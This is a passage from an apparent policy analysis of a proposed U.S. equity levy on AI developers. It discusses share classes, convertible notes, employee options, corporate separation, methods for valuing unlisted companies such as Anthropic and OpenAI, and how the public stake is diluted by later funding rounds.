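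It would be better to separate the fund's economic stake from its influence. The law could take the stake in shares that have a claim on profits and specify the influence directly, for instance one board seat in seven and access to the same information as other directors. Bearer-Friend and Polcz do not want the public to receive a controlling interest. They suggest that a legislature could reserve a quota of board seats, and cite German law, which reserves a proportion for workers' representatives and a higher proportion at larger companies. A quota would not depend on how the founders had arranged their votes, but Congress would have to defend openly how much control it was taking.

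Even with a seat on the board, the fund would lack some powers that others hold by contract. Before the listing, Anthropic had a voting agreement and an investors' rights agreement that were not public, and such contracts can grant powers that no class of stock carries. Zinner points out that many of the company's suppliers hold nonvoting shares but also have contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses rent. Giving the fund the same shares would give it none of those rights. A levy could require the company to disclose its side agreements and extend any shareholder rights in them to the fund, but the fund has no good claim to a supplier's right to collect rent, which is part of an ordinary business deal.

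The same arrangements show how easily a company could make a large gift of nonvoting shares. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government about the same percentage stake. If a law had let Anthropic choose which class of shares to hand over, Class N would have been the obvious choice.

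### Notes that turn into shares

Some of the largest claims on Anthropic became shares only when it listed. Amazon had invested largely through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares on agreed terms. The U.S. Senate bill taxes stock, so it would not apply to a note until the note converted.

Suppose a company has 100 shares and notes that will convert into 25 more. A 50 percent levy gives the fund 100 new shares, half of the new total of 200. When the notes convert, the total rises to 225 and the fund's stake falls to 44.4 percent. The bill then imposes an additional tax on the 25 new shares, so the company must issue another 25 to the fund. The fund then holds 125 of 250 shares, or 50 percent again. Under a one-time levy with no such clause, the fund would stay at 44.4 percent.

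Notes that convert into shares can be worth far more than the company borrowed through them. Anthropic had borrowed $6.2 billion through its notes but valued them at $108.6 billion on June 30, 2026, according to Mark (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows an $80.7 billion half-year loss*, a short post on an investment blog. The company carried the notes at their current market value, which rose with the price of the shares they would become. Accounting rules treat a rise in what a company owes as a loss, even when no cash leaves the company. Anthropic therefore reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing the notes, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

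By then Amazon's convertible notes were loans only in form, because converting them would bring shares worth more than seventeen times the $6.2 billion it would get back as repayment. Mowshowitz argues that the notes had in effect already converted. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that a portion had actually become preferred stock around the time of Anthropic's funding round in early 2026. A levy that mirrored every class of shares would have counted that stock immediately and ignored the remaining notes, though Amazon held both for the same purpose.

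*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon's remaining notes entitled it to a fixed 1.84 billion shares, worth about $152.8 billion at the offer price. At that price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, which implies roughly 18 billion shares, 16.2 billion of them held by others. If a levy had given the government a 50 percent stake in newly issued shares just before the notes converted, the conversion would have diluted that stake to about 47.3 percent. The lost 2.7 percentage points would have been worth about $40 billion.

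Some investors commit a fixed sum, so the number of shares they receive depends on the price. Seven suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of Class N shares at the offer price. Anthropic (2026) announced when the offering closed that this had bought them 313 million shares at $83 each. At $74, the middle of the planned range, they would have received 351 million. The suppliers bought stock, not notes, but many convertible notes also turn a fixed sum into shares at whatever price the next investors pay. A tax authority can count the shares behind a note like Amazon's in advance, but for a note with a fixed dollar value it has to guess the price or wait until the price is set.

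Counting shares also avoids a dispute over what the notes are worth. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the values Amazon and Anthropic gave the same notes in their filings differed by $15.7 billion. A levy of half the notes' value would have differed by almost $8 billion depending on whose accounts the government used.

A government could close the gap by counting notes as shares from the start. In the example, the fund would take 125 new shares at once, which would be exactly half of the total after the notes convert. If the company instead repaid the notes in cash, the fund would own 125 of 225 shares, or 55.6 percent, and the law would need a rule for returning the excess. If the law already gives the fund more shares whenever the company issues them, waiting for conversion is simpler and the fund loses little. Under a one-time levy, counting the notes at the start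 is safer when conversion is worth much more than repayment.

Either way, the law must prevent noteholders from adjusting their terms to escape the levy. Convertible notes commonly promise more shares after a share split, so that the holder's percentage does not fall. A noteholder might claim that a 50 percent levy, which doubles the number of shares, is equivalent to a split. In the example, the notes would then convert into 50 shares instead of 25, and the fund would receive 50 more to restore its half. The noteholder would end up with 50 of 300 shares, or 16.7 percent instead of 10 percent, and the original shareholders with 33.3 percent instead of 40 percent. The fund would still hold half, but the original shareholders would have borne part of the noteholder's levy.

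Ceilings on a holder's stake create a similar opening. If a ceiling stops an investor from converting, a levy that halves the investor's percentage would make room to convert more. Amazon agreed to a ceiling of 12 percent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Zinner puts Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.6 percent, so the ceiling evidently does not cover all of its shares at all times.

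Other notes are harder to classify. Rijo reports that the chipmaker Broadcom agreed to lend Anthropic $42 billion for chip rent at 9 percent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing, it would owe about $84 billion after eight years. This growing debt reduces what the fund would recover on its shares if the company failed, because lenders are paid before shareholders. But the loan finances equipment the business needs, and taxing it as equity would make that equipment more expensive. The better test is whether the lender can expect to share in the company's growth, and a fixed 9 percent return alone does not meet it.

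### Options and employee units

AI companies also promise stock to their staff. An option lets an employee buy a share at a fixed price, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of a free share after a period of work. Neither is stock when the company grants it. The U.S. Senate bill therefore treats the shares as newly issued when employees receive them, regardless of the grant date. Without this rule, a company could promise its staff millions of shares the day before the levy and keep them out of the calculation.

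A levy reduces the value of options by a larger percentage than the value of shares. Suppose a 50 percent levy reduces a share's value from $100 to $50. A restricted stock unit loses half its value. The gain from exercising an option to buy at $20 falls from $80 to $30, a loss of more than 60 percent, and an option to buy at $60 loses its entire $40 gain. The most recent recruits would usually lose the largest percentage, because they joined at the company's latest and highest valuation and so have the highest purchase prices. A company could reduce the purchase price of existing options, and a levy should probably permit this as long as it only restores ordinary employees' position and does not enrich the founders.

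Companies organised as partnerships, or as limited liability companies taxed as partnerships, often reward staff with units that share in profits. OpenAI used profit participation units before it moved to ordinary stock. The bill covers interests in a partnership's profits, so it would reach many such units immediately, unlike options. But giving the fund equivalent units may raise little money. A profits interest normally gives its holder a share only in growth after the grant date, whereas a capital interest includes a claim on what the company already owns. If a partnership is worth $100 billion and the fund receives new profits interests on the usual terms, the fund has no claim on that $100 billion. The law must specify whether the fund's units use the starting value of the employees' older units or the company's value on the day of the levy.

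### AI businesses inside larger companies

The Senate bill would give the corporate groups that include Google, Meta and xAI only 90 days to separate AI from their other business. eBay took almost ten months to split off PayPal, which already had its own name, customers and management. Google uses its AI models in its search engine, so it would have to decide which engineers, chips, data and contracts would go to which company before anyone could draw up separate accounts.

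Under the bill's definitions, a site can count as an AI data center without running any AI, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and its design allows for equipment that is liquid-cooled or uses a great deal of power. Google might therefore have to move some of the buildings that run its search engine into the AI company and then rent the capacity back.

If Alphabet separated Google's AI business into a new company, that company would have no price history. OpenAI has sold shares to outside investors several times, and xAI had its own funding rounds before SpaceX absorbed it. If Alphabet distributed the new company's shares to its own shareholders and listed them on an exchange, the market would price them on the first day of trading. If the company stayed unlisted, the government would own half of a business that no investor had priced separately.

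The original group's shareholders would also have a strong reason to put as little value as possible into the new AI company. After a 50 percent levy, they would own only half of it but all of the remaining business. Each $100 billion of patents, equipment or favourable contracts kept in the remaining business would save them $50 billion. Even after a complete separation, a 20-year supply contract signed on the last day before the split could keep reducing the new company's profits. The government would need its own valuers to examine the division before it took effect, and 90 days would give them very little time.

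The tax falls on the "separated entity", so if Google missed the separation deadline, there might be no such entity to issue the shares. The bill orders the Federal Trade Commission to enforce the separation, but the tax provision should also name a taxpayer until the separation is complete, most obviously the parent company.

The bill also does not define what it means for another business to "hold" an AI company. The term could cover only a parent with control, or it could cover any shareholder. Under the broader reading, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes in Anthropic (14.6 and 13.4 percent after its listing), and Microsoft would have to sell its stake in OpenAI. They would be selling just as the levy was doubling the number of shares, when the government would least want other large holders looking for buyers.

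A levy could avoid separating the AI business from its parent by taking a smaller stake in the whole group. Suppose a listed group is worth $3 trillion, including an AI business worth $600 billion. Half of the AI business is worth $300 billion, so the group could pay with 10 percent of its own shares. The fund would receive stock with a market price, and the group would have no reason to strip assets from its AI division. The main weakness is that the payment depends on an estimate of the AI business's value. If the business were worth $900 billion instead, the fund should have received 15 percent, and it would have collected $150 billion too little. The fund would also own part of an advertising or rocket business that Congress had not meant to tax, but it could sell those shares on an exchange, which it could not do with half of a new unlisted company.

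## Valuing a company priced only in private funding rounds

A government can take a percentage of an unlisted company without knowing what the company is worth. For a stake of *t*, the company issues *t*/(1 − *t*) new shares for each existing one, so the company and the tax authority can argue only about how many shares exist. A 5 percent stake requires 5.26 new shares for every 100 existing shares. Issuing only 5 would leave the public with 4.76 percent, a shortfall of about $2.4 billion if the company is worth $1 trillion.

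The U.S. Senate bill works this way, and its revenue threshold selects the taxpayers without a valuation too.

Other designs need a valuation. A levy of $10 billion payable in shares requires a price at which to credit each share. A law that exempts companies worth less than $100 billion needs a way to identify them, and a company that may pay cash instead of shares has to know how much to pay. Even under a percentage levy, a court needs a valuation to set compensation for shareholders, and the fund needs one for its own accounts.

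### Why the headline valuation is usually too high

After a funding round, newspapers report the post-money valuation, which applies the newest investors' price to every share. Those investors usually buy preferred shares, so the price they pay covers a liquidation preference as well as a stake in the company. The calculation therefore values every share as if it carried the same protection.

Suppose investors pay $100 million for 100 million preferred shares in a company that also has 900 million common shares. The post-money valuation is $1 billion. A buyer will later pay either $2 billion or $50 million for the company. At $2 billion, the investors would convert to common shares and receive $200 million. At $50 million, they would use their liquidation preference and take the whole price. Ignoring interest, $100 million is a fair price for their shares if the chance of the $2 billion sale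 is one in three. The company is then worth a third of $2 billion plus two-thirds of $50 million, or $700 million. The common shares receive money only in the $2 billion sale, so they are worth $600 million, or 67 cents each. The post-money valuation is therefore 43 percent too high for the company, and the $1 round price is 50 percent too high for a common share, even though the investors paid a fair price for their preferred shares.

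Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, applied this reasoning to 135 American "unicorns", venture-backed companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations averaged 48 percent above their estimates of fair value, and 14 were more than double. Common shares lacked the special protections, so the round price overstated their value even more, by 56 percent on average. By the study's estimates, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. The overstatement ranged from 5 to 188 percent, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Unicorn Valuations Inflated by Late-Stage Investor Protections*. The first version of the study gave an average of 50 percent and a maximum of 250 percent, and those figures still circulate.

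The two finance scholars used an option-pricing model, so called because a preferred share resembles a common share plus an option to sell it back at the purchase price. They read each company's charter and worked out what every class of share would receive at any sale or listing price. They then assumed that the company's value would rise and fall at random, with a volatility of 90 percent a year, until a sale, listing or winding-up at an unknown date. The last step was to search for the starting value at which the newest shares were worth exactly what the investors had paid. In symbols, they solved

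*I* = E[e^(−*rT*) · *f*(*X*)]

where *I* is the sum invested, *T* the time until the exit, *X* the company's value at that point, *f*(*X*) the amount the new shares would then receive, *r* the risk-free interest rate and E the average over all outcomes. For a standard preferred share bought at a post-money valuation of *P*, *f*(*X*) in a sale is the larger of (*I*/*P*)*X*, the investors' proportionate part, and the smaller of *I* and *X*, their preference.

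Their main illustration is the payments company Square. In October 2014 it sold 9.7 million preferred shares at $15.46 each, and multiplying that price by 388 million shares gave a valuation of $6 billion. But the new investors would be paid before everyone else in a sale, and Square had promised them at least $18.56 of stock per share in a listing. The model valued the company at $2.2 billion. Thirteen months later Square listed at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before counting the money raised in the listing, and the October 2014 investors received $93 million of extra stock.

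The terms of a funding round can affect a company's valuation more than its business does. In the first version of their study, Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) tested changes to a simple case in which a company raises $100 million on standard terms at a post-money valuation of $1 billion.

| Terms of the round | Overstatement of the company's value |
|---|---|
| Standard terms, $100 million raised | 30% |
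| Preference of 1.25 times the investment | 42% |
| Preference of twice the investment | 94% |
| New investors paid before earlier ones | 36% |
| Participation without a limit | 53% |
| Money-back guarantee in a listing | 56% |
| Standard terms, $400 million raised | 14% |
| Standard terms, $10 million raised | 44% |

Part of the 30 percent overstatement comes from the post-money formula including stock that companies have set aside for future employees but not yet issued. Leaving out this stock, which is 5 percent of the total in the example, reduces the overstatement to 23 percent.

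The result depends little on volatility, the hardest number to estimate. Varying it from 50 to 130 percent a year gave an overstatement of 26 to 31 percent in the standard case. The two scholars also found that companies with a large overstatement were more likely to end badly for their investors. The assumption that the newest investors paid a fair price is weaker. If they overpaid, the model will overvalue the company too.

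### How far the study applies to AI developers

The study predates the current AI companies. *The unicorn puzzle* uses a more recent sample of 639 American start-ups that reached unicorn status by September 2021, and asks why founders want that status so much that they grant investors special privileges to reach it. But its sample ends more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and a company that raises $65 billion in one round is very different from the typical company in either sample.

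The 48 percent average is probably too high for a developer like Anthropic. Its preferred shares had only the standard preference, which can never return more than the investors put in. If investors see a 10 percent chance of needing the preference, it can account for at most 10 percent of the price they pay. At least 90 percent then pays for an ordinary share, so the headline valuation is at most about 11 percent too high, apart from any overstatement caused by counting unissued stock. If they see a one-in-three chance, the maximum overstatement rises to 50 percent. Preferred shares also usually convert to common in a successful listing, which ends the preference, and Anthropic listed less than six months after its last private round.

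The model does not address a different problem in AI rounds, where cloud providers and chipmakers buy shares in their own customers. A chipmaker that expects to sell an AI developer $50 billion of equipment may accept a high share price to secure the order. Part of the round price then pays for the order, and a tax authority would have to read the supply contracts alongside the charter to estimate how much.

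### Appraisals, resales and forecasts

American companies already pay for valuations of their common shares. Section 409A of the tax code penalises employees whose stock options have a purchase price below the market value of the shares on the day of the grant, so employers commission an independent appraisal to set the price. These appraisals tend to be low. According to Gornall and Strebulaev, companies press their appraisers for low figures because an option with a lower purchase price is worth more to a recruit. One valuation firm told them that, in companies with at least three rounds of preferred funding, its 409A appraisals valued a common share at 35 percent of a preferred share on average. Their own estimate of a 56 percent overstatement implies that a common share is worth about 64 percent of a preferred share.

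The methods can give very different values for the same share, as they did for Square. Around the time of its 2014 round, the company gave employees many options to buy common shares at $9.11, which suggests an appraisal of about that amount. The round price was $15.46, and the option-pricing model implied about $5. Square later listed at $9, closest to the employees' exercise price. This is only one case, and Square's business changed in the year between the round and the listing, but it is a reason not to dismiss the tax appraisals.

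A tax authority could run the option-pricing model itself. Delaware charters are public, so it could get most of the terms without the company's help. But side agreements are usually private, and appraisers can choose their inputs to suit the client. Square valued its own common stock using volatilities of 44 to 47 percent, about half of what the two scholars used, and they believe this lowered the valuation.

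In an employee tender offer, a company arranges for investors to buy shares from its staff. These offers are useful for valuation because common shares are actually sold, but the price is often copied from the latest funding round. In February 2026 Anthropic was planning to let employees sell at a valuation of at least $350 billion, the same figure it was discussing with investors in a new round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). An authority that treated the tender and the round as two pieces of evidence would be counting one negotiation twice. The company also decides who may sell and how much, so the price does not have to balance supply and demand.

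Private resales are more independent but harder to observe. According to SmartAsset, a personal finance site, the markets for Anthropic's shares before its listing were limited, opaque and subject to the company's restrictions on transfers. Sellers also tend to start from the price set in the last funding round. Gornall and Strebulaev cite an offer of common shares in the online retailer Wish at $49, which the marketplace EquityZen advertised as 20.6 percent below the price recent investors had paid. Those investors had bought preferred shares, so if Wish had sold for $750 million, they would have recovered their money while the buyers of the common shares would have received nothing.

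Investment funds' published accounts do not solve this problem. Mutual funds that own unlisted shares usually value them all at the latest round price, whatever their class. After a 2015 round at the betting company DraftKings, John Hancock reported the same price for its newest preferred shares and its common shares, although the preferred shares were worth 35 percent more under the model. A public wealth fund could do better by accounting for contract terms, as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz does when it values its holdings. The firm reports that its figures are lower than other firms' as a result.

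The remaining method, discounted cash flow valuation, does not use share sales. It forecasts the cash a company will generate and reduces later amounts to reflect the delay and the risk. In the simplest version, a company that will generate *C* in cash next year, growing at a rate *g* forever, is worth *C*/(*d* − *g*), where *d* is the return investors require. If *C* is $50 billion, *d* is 10 percent and *g* is 5 percent, the company is worth $1 trillion. Raising *g* to 7 percent increases the value to $1.67 trillion, and nobody can forecast an AI developer's long-term growth to within two percentage points.

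PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note written before the company's accounts became public, shows the same sensitivity to a different input. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic kept about 44 percent of its revenue after paying the direct costs of its service. If that margin fell below 35 percent, PitchBook's estimate of fair value would drop by 70 to 81 percent. A company that wanted a low valuation could therefore defend it by forecasting slightly higher computing costs.

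### What happened to Anthropic's price in 2026

Anthropic is the best available test because it had private prices and then a public one within a year. The table shows the company's total value implied by each price. The April figure comes from a brokerage's estimate of $382 a share in private resales.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the price | Implied value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| February | Planned employee tender offer | At least $350 billion, before new money |
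| April | Estimated resale price | Nearly $600 billion |
| May 28 | Funding round | $965 billion |
| November 18 | Listing price | About $1.5 trillion |
| November 19 | Highest price on the first day of trading | More than $2 trillion |

Anthropic was worth far more in November than in May, even after subtracting the cash it had just raised, so the listing did not show that the May round had overstated its value. The company sold 956 million shares in the offering, and the banks' option to buy more added 147 million. At $83 a share, the total comes to about $91.6 billion. Suppliers paid another $26 billion in a private sale, bringing the new money to nearly $118 billion. If the $1.5 trillion valuation includes that money, the business was worth about $1.38 trillion without it, 43 percent more than the $965 billion at which investors had valued it in May.

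Gornall and Strebulaev compared different shares on the same day, while Anthropic's figures measure what happened to the company over six months, so the figures don't refute their finding. A valuation for a levy can contain both kinds of error, and at a fast-growing AI developer the age of the price is probably the larger one. Expectations were no more reliable than old prices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) notes that the listing valuation was below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion.

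By November the company had about eleven times as many shares as in May, so comparing prices per share would have been seriously misleading. The May investors paid $589.01 per share, by Forge's figures, and the public paid $83, an apparent fall of 86 percent. A law that uses the latest price per share must adjust it for any change in the number of shares that brought in no corresponding money or property.

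### The valuation rule in the Senate bill

Under the Senate bill, shares need to be valued only for the fund's accounts. The bill lets the Treasury value unlisted shares by "most recent transaction price, appraisal, or other reasonable valuation method" and requires a new valuation at least once a year. It does not rank these methods, define "transaction" or specify how to treat different classes of shares.

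The most obvious method, using the most recent transaction price, would overvalue the fund's shares if that price predates the levy, because the levy dilutes every share. Suppose a company has 100 billion shares and its last round valued them at $10 each, or $1 trillion in total. After a 50 percent levy there are 200 billion shares, each worth about $5. If the Treasury still used the $10 price, it would value the fund's 100 billion shares at $1 trillion instead of $500 billion, and the fund's yearly payments would be twice what the bill intends. The Treasury could avoid this by choosing another reasonable method, but adjusting for dilution should be compulsory, since every unlisted taxpayer would need it.

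The annual revaluation would not keep pace with AI companies either. At the start of December 2026, the Treasury could have valued OpenAI at $852 billion, the valuation from its March round, or at the $1.25 trillion it was seeking from new investors. With a 50 percent stake, the fund would report about $200 billion more wealth at the higher valuation. The Treasury would be somewhat tempted to choose that one, because larger payments to citizens are popular and a later administration might have to make any correction.

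### California's formula

California's Proposition 40 contained a much more precise rule. It would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of residents with at least $1 billion. The taxpayers were people, and they would have paid in cash, but the state would have had to value the same unlisted companies. Under the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, the presumed value of a stake in an unlisted business was

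percentage owned × (book value + 7.5 × average annual profit over three years)

Book value is what a company owns minus what it owes, according to its accounts. If the average profit was negative, the formula counted it as zero.

This formula suits a profitable family manufacturer better than an AI developer. A developer with a book value of $100 billion and three years of losses would be worth $100 billion under the formula, even if investors had just valued it at $965 billion. For the formula to produce $965 billion, the developer would have to earn an average of $115 billion a year. Accounting rules can also lower the formula's result when investors value a company more highly. Anthropic recorded a loss on its convertible notes for that reason, and under the formula such a loss would have reduced both its profits and its book value.

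The drafters therefore added a floor. The value could not be lower than the valuation in any funding round or other sale of equity within two years of December 31, 2026, unless the taxpayer proved by clear and convincing evidence that the earlier figure was significantly too high. For most large AI developers, the floor rather than the formula would have determined the tax. The floor also brought back the errors of post-money valuations. Because it applied to "any" round, a company that had raised money at $100 billion and a year later at $40 billion would be valued at $100 billion unless its owners proved that the newer price was right.

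Either side could replace the formula with a certified appraisal if it had clear and convincing evidence that the formula was substantially wrong. An appraiser whose error reduced the tax could face a penalty of up to 2 percent of the shortfall, or 4 percent for a gross error. The text also disregarded any feature added to an asset largely to reduce its appraised value, and it allowed no discount merely because the taxpayer owned a small part of a company. An equity levy could usefully borrow both rules.

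Critics objected most to the way it measured ownership. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that often opposes new taxes, pointed to a clause that presumed a taxpayer's percentage of ownership in a business was at least his percentage of the votes. Many founders hold shares with extra votes. Stout, a valuation firm, gives the example of someone with 55 percent of the votes and 10 percent of the economic interest, who might be presumed to own 55 percent, which would multiply the taxable value by 5.5. Stout acknowledges that the drafters read the clause differently and would value such shares in a listed company at the market price. But the objection would be hard to answer for the Anthropic founders' share, which has votes but no claim on profits and no market price. A levy on the company itself avoids this dispute because it does not require dividing ownership among individuals.

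Voters rejected Proposition 40 in November 2026. Its opponents had outspent its supporters by more than ten to one, and the health workers' union behind it plans to try again in 2028, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Proposition 42, a rival measure on the same ballot, will make that harder because it prohibits new state taxes on personal property such as business holdings and financial assets. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) reported in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that Proposition 42 had passed, when it had 54 percent of the vote with nearly 60 percent counted. It might block a California levy but cannot limit a federal one.

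### Who gains from a wrong valuation

Suppose Congress orders a company to pay $10 billion in common shares. The company's last round priced its preferred shares at $1.50, but a common share is worth $1. If the law credits common shares at the round price, the company issues 6.67 billion of them, and the public receives only $6.7 billion in value. The existing shareholders keep the other $3.3 billion. If the law instead uses a 409A-style appraisal that values common shares at 35 percent of the round price, or 52.5 cents each, the company has to issue 19 billion shares, and the public receives $19 billion.

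These figures ignore the fall in the share price that the levy itself causes. In a company worth $1 trillion, this reduces the value of a $10 billion levy by only about $0.1 billion, but the loss is much greater for a large levy. If the same company owed $500 billion and issued shares at their price before the levy, the fund would own a third of the company, worth $333 billion. It would need half of the shares to receive $500 billion, so the law should credit shares at their expected price after the levy.

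The same mistake can favour opposite sides, depending on what the valuation is for.

| Purpose of the valuation | If it is too high | If it is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dollar sum paid in shares | The public receives too little | The public receives too much |
| Percentage of value paid in cash | The company pays too much | The company pays too little |
| Size threshold | The levy reaches smaller companies than intended | Large companies escape |
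| Court-ordered compensation | The government pays too much | Shareholders receive too little |
| The fund's accounts | The fund appears richer than it is | The fund appears poorer than it is |

A company will therefore want a high valuation under one law and a low one under another. The government's position can also reverse. If a Treasury has announced a high value for the fund's shares and a court then orders it to pay compensation, shareholders' lawyers will quote that figure.

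If the company can choose between paying in cash and in shares, the public loses when the official valuation is too low and gains nothing when it is too high. If the levy is a 5 percent stake in a company worth $1 trillion, the public should receive $50 billion. With an official valuation of $700 billion, the company would pay $35 billion in cash. With a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the cash payment would be $75 billion, so the company would hand over the shares, worth $50 billion, instead. A company short of cash could not always choose the cheaper option, but a well-funded one such as Anthropic could. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand at the time of its filing.

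### How to reduce the errors

For a levy set in dollars, the simplest correction is to take the class of shares whose price investors set. If the newest preferred shares sold for $1.50 each, $10 billion of them at that price is worth about $10 billion. The tax authority then doesn't need an option-pricing model to estimate the difference between preferred and common values. The drawback is that the public receives a liquidation preference without paying for it, and much of the money for that preference would come from common holders if the company sold for a low price.

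Even then, the company could arrange a misleading price. It might sell $10 million of shares to a friendly investor at double the normal price and compensate the investor through generous terms or a separate contract. If the law used that price, the company would owe half as many shares and its owners would save $5 billion. SpaceX's August 2008 round shows how generous terms can support a high reported valuation. After several failed launches, the company promised new investors twice their money back and reported a valuation 36 percent above the previous round. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value had fallen by 67 percent, though they do not accuse it of manipulation. The law should therefore disregard small rounds, rounds without a substantial new outside investor, and rounds with unusual terms. It should also require the company to disclose every contract it signed with the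 buyers around the time of the sale.

Two appraisals, one for each side, are a common remedy in business disputes. Averaging the two works badly because each side gains by exaggerating. In the $10 billion example, where a common share is really worth $1, the company's appraiser might say $1.50 and the government's 80 cents. The average is $1.15, and the public receives $8.7 billion. If the company's appraiser says $2, the average rises to $1.40 and the public receives only $7.1 billion.

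A better method is to require a third appraiser to choose whichever of the two figures is closer to his own. If he believes the share is worth $1, he will choose the government's 80 cents over the company's $1.50, and the company will have to hand over $12.5 billion of stock. If the company's appraiser had said $1.10, the third appraiser would have chosen that figure and the company would have handed over $9.1 billion. This gives each side a reason to be moderate. But the three appraisers will probably start from the same funding round and company forecasts, so they may agree on a wrong answer. The government's appraiser needs the same access to contracts and internal plans as the company's appraiser.

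Appraiser penalties like California's would help a little. If an inflated appraisal cost the public $3.3 billion, a 4 percent penalty would be about $133 million. That would frighten most appraisal firms, but the company would still gain 25 times what the appraiser lost and could find ways to reimburse the appraiser, so most of the penalty should fall on the company.

The company could issue shares at a provisional price, then issue more or take some back when a reliable market price became available. This correction appears fairer than any appraisal, but the later price would also reflect everything that had happened since the shares were issued. A $10 billion levy on Anthropic at the May valuation would have given the public a little over 1 percent of the company, and by the listing that stake would have been worth about $14.3 billion. Correcting it to exactly $10 billion would have taken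 back 30 percent of the public's shares because the company had done well.

In a failing company, the correction would instead give the public more shares. If Square had owed $100 million in 2014 and paid in stock at the round price, the public would have received 6.5 million shares, worth $58 million at the listing. Square would then have had to issue another 4.6 million shares to make up the difference. Its newest investors had negotiated the same guarantee, and extending it to the public would have further diluted employees whose shares were already worth less than they had hoped. A levy with a full correction is a fixed debt payable in stock, so it gives the public no part of the company's growth.

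The correction should therefore cover only errors about the facts as they stood on the day of the levy, such as an undisclosed guarantee to investors, a wrong share count or a supply contract that inflated the round price. An appraiser can recalculate the value on that day using the correct facts and ignore later events. The law could allow several years for this, as Proposition 40 did by giving the state ten years to issue notices of underpaid tax.

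If Congress wants to raise a specific dollar amount, it can also value the company once, before passing the law, and write the levy as a percentage. Suppose it wants about $10 billion from a company with a post-money valuation of $965 billion and believes that figure is 10 percent too high. It would then value the company at about $877 billion and set the levy at 1.14 percent. If the company is worth a tenth more or less than that, the public receives shares worth about $11 billion or $9 billion, and nobody has to reopen the assessment. A separate percentage for each named company would look arbitrary and invite a constitutional challenge, so the rate would have to be the same for the whole industry. The dollar amount from any one company would therefore be only an estimate.

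## Keeping the public stake through later funding rounds

A levy sets the public's percentage on one day, and every later issue of shares to someone else reduces it. If a company sells 10 percent of itself in each of four funding rounds, a 5 percent stake falls to 5 × 0.9⁴, or about 3.3 percent. Large listed companies pay for much of their investment out of profits and often buy back shares, so their owners worry less about dilution. Unlisted AI developers sell new shares often and in huge amounts. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), OpenAI's March 2026 round came to $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, although $35 billion of the money depended on a listing or a technical milestone. The full round equals about 14 percent of the company.

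These companies also pay their staff in shares. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), or about $6 billion in total. OpenAI told investors to expect that total to grow by about $3 billion a year through 2030, according to TechSpot. *AI Investors’ Dilution Dilemma; Dueling Open Letters for Maguire* (Muppidi and Mascarenhas) points out that founders and investors tend not to worry much about this cost before a listing, because it uses no cash.

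### A smaller percentage of a larger company

The fund loses no money when new investors pay a fair price. Suppose it owns 5 percent of a company worth $90 billion, a stake worth $4.5 billion. The company sells new shares for $10 billion and is then worth $100 billion. The fund's stake falls to 4.5 percent but is still worth $4.5 billion.

Anthropic's recent history shows how far a stake's value and percentage can diverge. The table tracks a hypothetical 5 percent stake, worth $8.5 billion just before the September 2025 round. The data for the first two rounds come from InterCapital, an investment firm, and the $1.5 trillion listing value comes from *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026). The calculation leaves out shares issued to staff and noteholders, which would have reduced the percentage further.

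| Sale of new shares | New money | Value afterwards | Stake | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 4.6% | $8.5 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 4.3% | $16 billion |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 4.0% | $39 billion |
| November 2026 listing and private sale | $118 billion | $1.5 trillion | 3.7% | $55 billion |

Dilution reduces the fund's share of later gains. If a company's value rises by another $1 trillion, a 3.3 percent stake gains $33 billion and a 5 percent stake gains $50 billion, though the new investors' money may have paid for some of that growth.

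Dilution also reduces the fund's share of the votes, which matters most for a large stake. A fund with exactly half of the votes can block any ordinary proposal, but a single round that sells 10 percent of the company leaves it with 45 percent and no veto, whereas a holder of 5 percent never had a veto. The law could protect the fund's votes separately from its financial stake, as Anthropic's founders did with their single share, which keeps 50.1 percent of the general vote however many other shares the company issues. A public share with a fixed fraction of the votes would reduce other holders' influence but would not dilute their claim on profits.

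Accepting dilution is therefore a reasonable choice for a small levy. The public stake would also be diluted under the one-time payment that Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose, unless the law added some protection.

### Buying into each round

Venture investors often negotiate a right to buy enough of each new round to keep their percentage. The right is fair to everyone else because the holder pays the same price as other buyers, but the holder needs cash to use it. A fund would have needed $6.1 billion to keep a 5 percent stake through OpenAI's March round, and $61 billion to keep a 50 percent stake.

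The fund in the U.S. Senate bill would consist of levied shares and the income from them, so companies that pay no dividends would give it nothing to spend. It could sell shares in one developer to buy shares in another, but that would shrink its stake in the first. The bill also forbids using the fund's money to help an insolvent AI company or prevent one from failing, so the fund would have to stay out of a rescue round, where the price is lowest and the dilution heaviest.

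### Protection against a lower price

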